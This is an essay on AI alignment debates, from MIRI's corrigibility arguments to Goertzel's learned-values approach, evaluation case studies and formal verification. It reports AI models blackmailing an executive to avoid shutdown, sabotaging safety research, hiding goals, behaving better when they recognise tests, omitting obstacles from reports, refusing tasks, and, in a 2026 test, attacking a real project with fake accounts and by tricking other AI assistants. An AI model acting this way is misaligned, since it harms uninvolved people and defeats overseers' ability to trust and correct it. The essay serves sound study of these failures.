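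MIRI's argument drew partly on its earlier failure to find a formula for a corrigible agent, one that would accept a shutdown without seeking it. An agent that values continuing more than being shut down has a reason to resist, and one that values shutdown more has a reason to provoke its operators into pressing the button. An agent that values the two equally has no reason to keep the button working. Yudkowsky reported that MIRI's researchers had found no coherent solution, and he expected almost any goal to give a capable agent a reason to stay running.

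His last claim was that most AI safety researchers chose problems on which they could appear to succeed, and that a billion dollars more would buy mostly noise. He had made a similar complaint in 2013 about people who settle for rough methods, so this part of his argument doesn't depend on deep learning. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* supports some of this with numbers. At the time, about seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees were on its scalable alignment team, and very little research anywhere addressed the core difficulties with a plan for solving them within five years. But if so few people were trying, it's hard to be confident that many more would fail.

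### Disagreement inside and around MIRI

Yudkowsky and Soares held the most pessimistic view at MIRI. According to a footnote in the January 2024 update, both thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Others at MIRI had different levels of hope.

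MIRI's Lisa Thiergart added a dissent to the same update. She agreed that public communication could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the long term. She wanted MIRI to hire more people for experimental work. She thought government advisers and AI companies still needed strong technical arguments, ideally based on experiments, about why AI is dangerous and which safety standards would help. She also expected persuading the companies' decision-makers to achieve more than regulation would in the next one to three years. Her position was closer to Goertzel's method than to MIRI's new strategy, though she wanted the experiments to support regulation.

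The commenter who guessed that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches saw this as a reason for hope, since someone with different ideas might solve the problem within ten years or even much sooner. The commenter worried that MIRI's pessimism and the general move towards policy would discourage the people most likely to make such progress.

Another reader worried that MIRI might lose the credibility to warn about anything else if it told everyone that alignment was very hard and the next few years then brought real or apparent progress. Someone who accepted that risk replied that if MIRI turned out to be wrong about the difficulty, people should trust it less on other subjects and listen to the organizations that had judged better.

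Informed people no longer share a rough sense of how hard alignment is, so MIRI can't treat its own estimate as common ground. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment made no further progress. Transformer's article disagrees with the optimists.

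### Whether any evidence could count against the argument

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book brought the argument to a general audience. It became a New York Times bestseller, and by June 2026 it was available in seven other languages, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). The book argues that engineers can test their ideas only before an AI can kill everyone, but the ideas have to work once it can.

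*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, is one of the most detailed attacks on the book. They complained that the book relies on parables and offers almost no experimental evidence that training produces alien goals. The closest thing they found was a list in its online appendix, which included models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated at programming or flattered their users. They replied that these are all recognizably human faults. They also accused Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining every new result after the fact and never making a clear prediction.

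A LessWrong user, S.K., replied to the essay point by point. S.K. argued that some models have developed a fixation on spirals, which is hard to call a human drive. S.K. also argued that human drives would be little comfort, since ordinary people have taken part in genocide. This second argument weakens the book's claim that AI goals will be alien, but keeps its conclusion that they may be dangerous.

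Yudkowsky has made predictions, so the charge that he never does is too strong. He was wrong about neural networks and commercial AI, but right that an AI could understand human values without acting on them. A fairer complaint is that his confidence in disaster barely changed after his forecasts failed. That is reasonable if the forecasts had little to do with the danger, but then he should be able to say what would change his mind.

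People could refute one claim in *AGI Ruin* before anyone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knows how to give a network a particular goal, or how to check that it has that goal except by watching its behaviour. He would be wrong if some researchers could give networks goals of their choosing and others, without being told the goals, could reliably identify them from the networks' internals. Success on today's models would remove one of his main reasons for pessimism, though it would not prove that the method works on a superintelligence.

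Barnett and colleagues also compare suspicion of an AI that acts friendly with suspicion of a coworker who brings cookies to the office. The coworker could be a poisoner, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. However, people know a lot about coworkers, very few of whom have ever poisoned anyone, and have no comparable experience with superintelligence. Still, if skilled deception comes fairly late, as Yudkowsky supposes, an AI too weak to hide a bad goal should reveal it, so good behaviour from such an AI is evidence about its goals. That evidence weakens as models get better at recognizing tests, and S.K. thinks the best models already recognize them.

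Their objection to the comparison with evolution is stronger. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little of what a brain learns in a lifetime. Training adjusts every weight in a network directly, so it is more like a person's upbringing. People raised to think that charging interest is wrong usually do. S.K. answered that people raised to condemn adultery still commit it. Both examples are fair and suggest that training shapes values a good deal without guaranteeing conduct. Finer control also helps only when the scores distinguish good goals from bad ones. In the example of the honest reports, a developer could set every weight precisely and still have no reason to prefer the honest model.

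Barnett and colleagues also doubt that AI will jump from being easy to switch off to being able to take over the world. Microsoft, they note, is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world, and they expect AI to pass through a similar stage, in which people can notice problems and fix them. Some readers of *AGI Ruin* had already suggested that many researchers don't plan for a pivotal act because they expect plenty of early warnings and smaller disasters first. How much such a stage would help depends on how long it lasts and whether developers fix the causes of the problems they find or only the symptoms.

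### From possible to almost certain

In his 2025 response to the book, Goertzel said that Yudkowsky and Soares infer that extinction is almost certain from the fact that nobody can rule it out, just as the institute had done in 2010. He also argued that intelligence and compassion tend to go together, because mammals are both more intelligent and warmer than reptiles. But mammals nurse their young, and parental care may explain the warmth better than intelligence does. A reader of his response noted that he had also overstated the book's claim, which covers only superintelligence built with something like current techniques. Goertzel thinks those techniques are the wrong ones, so the two sides are closer on this point than his title suggests.

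The estimated chance of disaster depends on how one divides up the problem. Suppose disaster requires that training produces a bad goal, that tests miss it and that nobody can recover afterwards. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of disaster is about 51%. Now suppose survival requires developers to solve ten separate problems at the first attempt, with an 80% chance of solving each. Their chance of solving all ten is about 11%. Yudkowsky's long list of problems encourages the second kind of calculation. Goertzel could reply that the problems may not be separate, since an AI that really cared about people would avoid most of them at once.

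The list therefore doesn't provide enough support for near certainty, but the case for caution doesn't depend on it. S.K. remarked that even a 20% chance of genocide, with an 80% chance of utopia, would be a good reason not to build the AI. MIRI's May 2026 wording, that catastrophe is the most likely outcome, is also easier to defend than the book's title.

### If alignment had been easy

All these arguments are about how hard alignment is. In December 2025, Wei Dai, who had been arguing with Yudkowsky about strategy since 2004, tried to show in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that MIRI's original plan was bad however hard alignment is. Around 2013, MIRI still hoped to build a world-changing Friendly AI. Dai argued that a small team would have had to rely on its own disputed theory of ethics, could not have been confident of finding every hidden flaw, and would have gained enormous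 power without the consent of most of the world. Dai also thought the plan had drawn others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, into the race and made it harder for anyone calling for a pause to get a hearing.

Dai's best example is that cryptographers have published security proofs for systems that whole research communities could examine, and years later people have broken a few of them because the proofs rested on wrong assumptions. A secretive team in a hurry would have been much less likely to catch such a mistake in a harder problem. Dai thought it lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas had fallen far short, because a design that almost worked might have tempted MIRI to switch it on.

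One commenter argued that the plan was very bad but might still have been better than the alternatives, because somebody was going to build superintelligence and a large government project would also have had hidden flaws, disputed ethics and too much power. This commenter also doubted that MIRI's attempt to build Friendly AI had started the race. Yudkowsky's talks and introductions may have helped to start DeepMind, but he could have done the same without planning to build anything. Another commenter, who had spent many hours with MIRI's researchers over about a decade, didn't recognize the plan Dai described. In their experience, MIRI was trying to solve alignment, build up a research field and improve the judgement of future decision-makers. After this discussion, Dai removed a phrase about taking over the world from his post but maintained that the plan had been real before the second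 commenter arrived.

A third commenter said that if MIRI had solved the problem, checked the solution many times and worked out a fair way to govern the result, going ahead might have been right. Dai replied that speed and secrecy would have ruled out both the checking and the fair process. Dai's objection seems right, and it applies to any company now racing to build superintelligence in private. It also means the case against racing depends less on MIRI's estimate of the technical difficulty, which more optimistic researchers now dispute.

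### What one failed programme can show

MIRI's failure is evidence that alignment is hard, but one failed attempt is weak evidence. As a rough illustration, suppose a good team would have a 2% chance of solving the problem if it is very hard and a 20% chance if it is moderately hard, and that both cases are equally likely at first. After one failure, the probability that the problem is very hard rises only from 50% to 55%. After 20 independent failures, it would be about 98%.

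But the attempts were not independent if many of the people involved shared the same assumptions. If 20 attempts amounted to only three independent ones, the probability would be about 65%. So the comment about 10 to 20 original thinkers greatly affects how much anyone can infer from their lack of success.

MIRI's mathematicians were also working on a different problem from the one companies face. They studied ideal agents with exact goals, and their failure to describe a corrigible one suggests that corrigibility doesn't come naturally to such agents. Unlike those agents, a language model may have no single goal that it pursues above everything else. In that case, the difficulty with the shutdown button may be less severe, or may appear only as training makes the model more single-minded. For trained systems, Yudkowsky's claims about what training produces matter more than the history of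 MIRI's research, and researchers can test some of those claims on existing models.

The claim that nobody will solve alignment in time is easier to support than the claim that it is extremely hard, because even a moderately hard problem can take longer than the time available. In the 2023 poll, the median forecast from MIRI's researchers put AGI around 2032. In 2025, MIRI's *The Problem* declined to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. A field with few people and no agreed method could easily miss such a deadline, even if the solution turned out to be simple.

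## Whether training and testing can give AI systems human values

An AI system can describe a human value correctly and then act against it. Goertzel thought people could teach an AI to act well by living with it and correcting it. Yudkowsky expects training to produce systems that know what people want but pursue something else. Researchers can test some of these claims by experimenting on language models.

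The old arguments often confused specifying values with understanding them and acting on them. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to schedule operations. The AI understands the hospital's values if it can predict which patients the doctors would treat first. The hospital has specified those values if it has a procedure that ranks any schedules the way the doctors would. The AI acts on those values if it produces the schedules that rank highest, even when nobody checks.

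### What GPT-4 changed

Matthew Barnett, who later helped write the Mechanize essay against Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had made specifying human values much easier than MIRI once expected. He had in mind stories like Yudkowsky's, in which a person wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building and a genie throws her out of it. Soares told a similar story in a 2017 talk. In his example, Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, as fiction goes.

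GPT-4 generally does what its users mean, and it gives sensible answers when they ask whether an outcome is good or bad. Barnett argued that developers could soon describe any outcome to such a model, ask how good it is, and use the answers as a human value function about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement. GPT-4 reports its judgements openly, whereas an AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or keep quiet. Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about people, or that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand human values.

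Yudkowsky's reply still dealt mostly with understanding. He wrote that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because developers have to get something complicated into the AI's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into its predictions. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need good bearings, but whose prospects shouldn't seem any more hopeful because bearings have improved.

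Soares recalled predicting in late 2021 or early 2022 that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. A reader pointed out that GPT-3 was already out by then, while Barnett was asking how opinions had changed since about 2007. A 2016 paper by Soares partly supports both sides. He wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task", and warned in the abstract that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act as they intended. MIRI evidently thought both problems were hard, and one of them has turned out easier.

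Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. Barnett suspected that this explained the mistake about specification. If AI learned to understand language only just before it became dangerous, he reasoned, nobody would have time to use that understanding to make it safe. A year after his post, Barnett put his point more simply, saying that around 2015 many people on LessWrong expected an AI to follow a flawed goal rigidly and literally, and that language models usually don't. He seems to be right, and this counts against the stories that liken AI to a genie or an enchanted broom that follows orders too literally.

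Soares's better objection was that an ordinary person's judgement isn't good enough for a superintelligence to optimize. Suppose that for one in every 10,000 plans, a model that rates plans mistakenly gives the top score to a terrible one. Someone who asks it about ten plans has only a 0.1% chance of seeing such a mistake. An AI that searches a million plans for the best score will find about 100 of them, all scored at least as high as any good plan. A value function that works well for a person asking questions may therefore fail when a powerful AI searches for the highest-scoring plan.

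Another reader objected that anyone can write a short program that phones a stranger and asks what is good, which nobody thinks would solve alignment. Others answered that developers can build a language model into an AI's own thinking, where the model, unlike the stranger, can follow every step at full speed. This is a good answer to the problem of specifying human values, but the AI must still be motivated to act on the model's judgments.

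Bensinger doubted that training would give AI systems human values. Like Yudkowsky in 2022, he argued that training corrects false beliefs better than bad goals. A critic replied that developers choose what training rewards, so they can penalize bad conduct as reliably as false beliefs. Bensinger answered that an AI with some other goal could still score perfectly by working out what its developers want. He added that an AI with half of human values is under no pressure to acquire the rest. The critic disagreed, arguing that once an AI has learned not to lie, training will correct it on finer points, such as when a lie is justified.

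One participant in the discussion framed the problem in terms of simplicity. Training favours simple ways of fitting the data, and a better model of the world makes human values simpler to point to, but it does the same for every other goal. The question is therefore whether a good goal is simpler for the network than a bad goal that would earn the same score, which rereading old essays could not settle.

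### How closely AI companies follow Goertzel's plan

In 2010, Goertzel proposed that researchers build early AI systems, study their ethics and develop a theory from the results. AI companies now do much of this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Researchers notice a problem in a model's behavior, guess the cause and test the guess by experiment. They then look for a fix that also works on tests that differ from the training, apply it to a large model and watch for surprises.

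The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also tests advanced models. In its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) checked whether four leading models would sabotage research. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, although two of the models often refused tasks.

Theory is well behind the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues found several methods that work, but they don't fully understand why, which limits how well they can predict the methods' effects in a new setting. Goertzel wanted a solid theory before humanity decided whether to go further. Researchers also have to infer a language model's goals largely from its behavior, whereas OpenCog's goals were meant to be explicit.

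Commercial deadlines leave less time for study than Goertzel assumed in his plan. Claude 4 was the first family of models that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training. It found several faults, including a willingness to blackmail people. Anthropic released those models and put the main remedies into later ones.

Companies also keep most of their work private, whereas OpenCog's code was open to anyone. After a series of incidents in 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR got wide access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. But outsiders usually can't repeat a company's experiments on the same models with the same training data, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods may give different results at other laboratories. This is a serious handicap if Goertzel's approach is to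 work as a science, because mistakes last longer when few people can find them.

### Teaching a model the reasons

The strongest evidence for learned values comes from Anthropic's attempt to stop its models from blackmailing people. In the best-known test, a model reads company emails showing that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time.

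Kutasov and colleagues first trained a related model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faces a similar temptation and resists. On three tests that gave the model chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, its average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and deleted those instructions before training. This reduced the rate to about 3%. The assistant behaved properly in both sets of transcripts, so the difference in results apparently came from the reasons it gave.

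In the next set of examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant gives a careful answer based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. The AI faces no temptation in these examples, but training on 3 million tokens of them worked as well on the tests as training on 85 million tokens of the AI resisting temptation. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

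The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. The best mixture reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories resembled the test. In a separate experiment, the gains from the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.

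Goertzel and Pitt recommended in 2012 that teachers explain their corrections, and these results support that advice. But Goertzel and Pitt also thought abstract lessons about ethics would do little until an AI had some practice, whereas Claude got better at resisting temptation by reading about principles and advising other people. This supports the idea that AI can learn values, but it also suggests that much of the learning can happen without the shared life that Goertzel thought necessary.

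Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. The score is better evidence for Opus 4.5 than for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic trained those two, but not Opus 4.5, on scenarios like the test. Despite that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Even without such training, 1,000 runs without misconduct would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 cases of misconduct in a million similar situations.

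Someone who favours parallel development can point out that no theorem predicted these results. Researchers learned how much reasons matter only by building the models, finding the fault and trying several remedies. Someone who wants proof first would doubt that the training changed the model's goals, since a model can learn to write admirable reasons and act on different ones.

Two findings partly support that doubt. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the tests when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Models also answered differently when researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked what "you" believe, and this was still true of Opus 4.5. Training seems to have created a well-behaved character that the model doesn't always play. Still, a model that had only memorized the right answers to the tests wouldn't have improved so much from training on giving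 advice about other people's problems.

### When one bad habit spreads

Training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can also make it behave badly on others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. About 20% of the model's answers to a set of unrelated questions were then hostile or harmful, and it sometimes argued that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers. The wider effect disappeared when the researchers kept the code the same but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model had therefore apparently learned from the deceit, not from the code alone.

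Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples could largely repair a model spoiled this way. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic case, in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. It also began to sabotage safety research and to reason about hiding its goals. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, it still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared.

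These experiments count against Bensinger's claim that nothing pulls the parts of human values together. A model that learned one kind of bad behavior acquired many others, and Claude improved in many ways after learning to give good advice. Networks seem to associate good traits with one another and bad traits with one another, probably because the writing they learned from does. This supports Goertzel's view that values are less fragile than the institute thought.

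But the experiments also support the proof-first side on control. Developers who trained models to write a certain kind of code, or to score well on programming tasks, unintentionally changed how the models treated people. They noticed because the models were bad at hiding the change. Goertzel would answer that researchers found remedies within a year. Proof-first researchers would reply that nobody had foreseen the need for them.

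### An attack on a stranger's software

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked uninvolved people during a test by AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, and the safeguards that normally block hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that affected real people or organizations outside the exercise.

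In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, report that it created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and tried to trick other AI programming assistants into helping. The attack failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that nobody came to real harm. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

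Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. During a long task, software periodically replaces the older part of a model's record with a summary. The researchers stopped the run just before the attack and added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

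After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually wrote that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Even after 16 edits, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. The explicit order therefore prevented most attacks, but the knowledge that a stranger would suffer apparently didn't stop the model.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm. The result depends partly on the question used. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models clearly acted against their own answers. Still, this is the most direct evidence so far that a language model can understand a value and fail to act on it during the same task.

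Mythos 5's written reasoning suggests how this happens. The model often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI programming assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honest mistakes would probably have sometimes favoured the opposite conclusion. In many other runs the models never considered the harm. Depending on the model, they considered it in 11% to 57% of attacks.

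Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blamed poor security and two faults in its models' alignment: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. Järviniemi and colleagues suggested that the training might carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't check this without details of the training. Kutasov and colleagues had found something similar in Claude 4, whose safety training consisted mostly of conversations and worked poorly when the model acted as an agent. Anthropic had used its improved methods on every model it released from Opus 4.5 to May 2026, so it presumably also used them on Mythos 5, released the following month.

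To the proof-first side, this is the failure Yudkowsky described in 2013, and it occurred in a model whose makers had worked hard to prevent it. A supporter of parallel development would reply that the attack failed and that researchers learned a great deal by replaying it. Both descriptions are accurate, but Goertzel's plan assumed that people could study early systems without endangering anyone else, and here the maintainer became part of an experiment without agreeing to it. AISI has since changed how it isolates and monitors its tests.

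### Good conduct in front of examiners

Newer Claude models did better, and Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness may partly explain it, because Opus 5.5 more often wrote that someone might be testing its alignment, and models that notice they might be being tested generally don't attack.

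The two explanations can produce the same scores. Suppose two models attack in 40% of the runs they take for real work, and never attack when they recognize a test. If the older model recognizes 10% of the tests, examiners will measure an attack rate of 36%. If the newer one recognizes 95%, they will measure 2%, although it is just as dangerous in real work. Examiners can analyze separately the runs where a model shows no sign of recognizing the test, but a model may recognize a test without writing that down.

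Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, as if this made the attack acceptable. A model may do things it would otherwise avoid if it thinks it is in a harmless exercise, but behave better than usual if it thinks examiners are judging its character. Järviniemi and colleagues advise examiners to take misconduct seriously even when a model correctly says that its surroundings are simulated, because some models say the same thing during real use.

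They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognized the simulation too often for the results to mean much. In a different set of simulations, described in UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra carried out forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's newest models, by contrast, attacked less than their predecessors, so more capable models do not consistently behave better or worse.

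OpenAI's next models had mixed results. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often finished a job without mentioning an obstacle, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, greatly reduced these omissions. According to OpenAI's safety report on the models, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated.

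A parallel developer would see ordinary progress here, in which one fault shrinks, another appears and developers find a partial fix. A proof-first critic would see the omissions as a sign that the system has learned to make its reports look good. Neither reading is certain, since a model may also leave something out through carelessness. But the fix came from instructions to the model, so it doesn't show that the model values candour for its own sake.

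### Whether the lessons reach stronger models

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, *Forbes Australia* reported. He worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the way developers grade them.

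Christiano's warning matters partly because he had spent years on methods that Yudkowsky considered hopeless. It also concerns a weakness in the best results on learned values. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating. The more companies train models by rewarding results, the more the models' conduct depends on whether every reward measures what the companies want. Proof-first researchers have long expected this, and they would add that a stronger model finds more ways to earn a reward without doing the job. Goertzel's side would see a fault in the grading that developers can study and correct. Christiano's forecast shows that an informed researcher is worried, but an experiment on how often graders miss cheating would be better evidence of who is right.

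Experience so far suggests that remedies carry over from one model to the next, though mainly for the problem developers had in mind. Training on conversations made chatbots behave acceptably, but it failed when the same kind of model began to use tools. Anthropic's newer training dealt with blackmail, but Mythos 5 then attacked a stranger's project during a long hacking task. Each new ability created situations that earlier tests hadn't covered. Souly and colleagues had found no confirmed sabotage in April, three months before the attack, but they had tested different models on different tasks.

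This pattern supports Goertzel's side as long as each new failure is small enough to learn from. The proof-first side has always said that one of them will be too large for that. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they have no systematic evidence about how well their methods work as models grow. They also note that models were not yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to be catastrophic. AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

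AI systems from more than one company have misbehaved, both in laboratories and in real use. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic looked for misconduct in models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. Its report also describes a real case in which a volunteer who maintained a software library rejected a contribution from an OpenClaw agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

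Yudkowsky and Soares expect stronger models to develop alien motives that become disastrous in situations unlike their training. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay on this argument, grants that the concern has force but finds it less worrying than they do. The excuses Mythos 5 made were not very alien, since people also persuade themselves that a victim doesn't count when they badly want to finish something. Developers can anticipate a familiar fault like this more easily than a strange one, but nobody would want a superhuman AI to have it.

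### Results that would change either side's mind

A proof-first researcher should become more hopeful if developers could use weak models to predict accurately how much stronger ones will behave. A company could develop a training method on small models and publish a forecast of how often a far more capable model would misbehave on long, unfamiliar tasks. Outside examiners would then measure the rate in real work, where the model could not behave well just because it recognized a test. One accurate forecast might be luck, but several in a row, across large jumps in ability, would be hard to reconcile with the claim that good conduct in weak systems is little evidence of good conduct in strong ones. Yudkowsky could still object that none of these models had a real chance to take over the world. But he would then be relying on a sudden change at some level of ability, and he should say roughly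 where he expects it.

A supporter of parallel development should lose confidence if each generation of models brought a new and more serious kind of misconduct despite growing efforts to prevent it, because researchers would be learning too slowly. It would be worse if training against a fault taught models to conceal it. Anthropic has seen a mild version of this, because training on scenarios like its blackmail test improved the scores much more than conduct elsewhere. The most damaging discovery would be a model that passed every test but deliberately did serious harm in ordinary use, from a motive it had held all along.

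AISI and Anthropic could settle part of their disagreement about the newer models sooner than that. They could agree on what counts as misconduct, then compare how older and newer models behave in ordinary long programming jobs, where the models have less reason to suspect a test. Companies already have records of many such jobs, but outsiders can study them only with the company's permission.

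## What formal proof can now guarantee about AI systems

Formal verification means using computer-checked mathematics to prove that a program meets a specification, a precise written statement of what the program must do. Such a proof can cover every situation of a given kind, including ones nobody has thought of, while tests cover only the situations examiners try. Formal verification takes much less work than it did in 2010, but how much it can do for AI safety depends on what people can specify.

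### A pump that keeps its limit

Suppose the specification for an insulin pump requires that it never deliver more than 10 units within any 60 minutes. Before each dose, the program adds up what it has given in the past 60 minutes and refuses the dose if the new total would exceed 10 units.

The proof that the program meets the specification starts with the last dose in any 60-minute period. Before allowing that dose, the program checked that it and all the doses from the previous 60 minutes added up to at most 10 units. The other doses in the period all fall within those 60 minutes, so the period contains at most 10 units. This is true for every possible sequence of requests, whoever makes them, so the limit would hold even if a neural network that nobody understands chose the doses.

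The pump can still hurt the patient. Eight units are within the limit but could put someone whose blood sugar is already low into a coma, and the specification doesn't mention blood sugar. A pump that never delivered any insulin would also meet the specification. The proof also assumes the clock is right. If the clock jumps forward an hour, the program will allow another 10 units straight away.

Real proofs have similar gaps. *Who Watches the Watchers* discusses a compression program that its developers verified in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, without saving any space. The theorem also covers only files that the compressor made, but an attacker would send the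 decompressor some other file.

Writing formal proofs is suitable work for AI because nobody has to trust the author of a proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, pointed out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again. The checker is a small program that experts can examine closely, but it can have bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that in the summer of 2026 a bug in Lean's core briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. Yudkowsky's case for proof had already allowed for a faulty checker.

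### Adding a model of the world

To include blood sugar in the specification, the company would need a mathematical model of how food, exercise and insulin affect it. Such models are central to the revived programme for provably safe AI.

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only path to controllable AGI, because even a superintelligence can't do what is mathematically impossible. They expected AI to do the work that had been too hard for people, by writing programs together with proofs about them and turning what a neural network had learned into ordinary code that people could verify.

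In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, divided the task of guaranteeing an AI's safety into three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect things outside it. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, provided the model is right. For an insulin pump, the model would describe the patient's body, and the specification might require the yearly chance of dangerously low blood sugar to stay below one in a million.

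The verifier's proof can be a certificate, which is hard to find but easy to check. For example, to prove that a marble rolling in a bowl will come to rest at the bottom, it is enough to show that friction keeps reducing its energy until it lies still there. This avoids having to trace every path the marble might take. For a power grid controlled by a neural network, an AI could search for a quantity that behaves like the marble's energy, and a much simpler program could confirm that this quantity always falls.

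Goertzel's old objection that such proofs depend on our understanding of the world is serious here. Engineers can model a power grid fairly well, but a general-purpose assistant advises millions of people, and a model of its effects would have to predict what they all do with the advice. Developers can make such a model deliberately pessimistic, so that reality is unlikely to be worse than it assumes. But a model pessimistic enough to cover everything people might do with advice may not allow the assistant to give any.

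### Britain's programme changes course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme, which Dalrymple led at first, set out to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped the demonstrations would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that blocks any action without a proof of safety.

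The programme has since given up much of this. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple cancelled a competition to train specialized AI for the work shortly before applications closed, because ordinary frontier models had improved faster than he expected and he thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this strand to software tools. It later dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the original plan assumed companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, an assumption that proved false.

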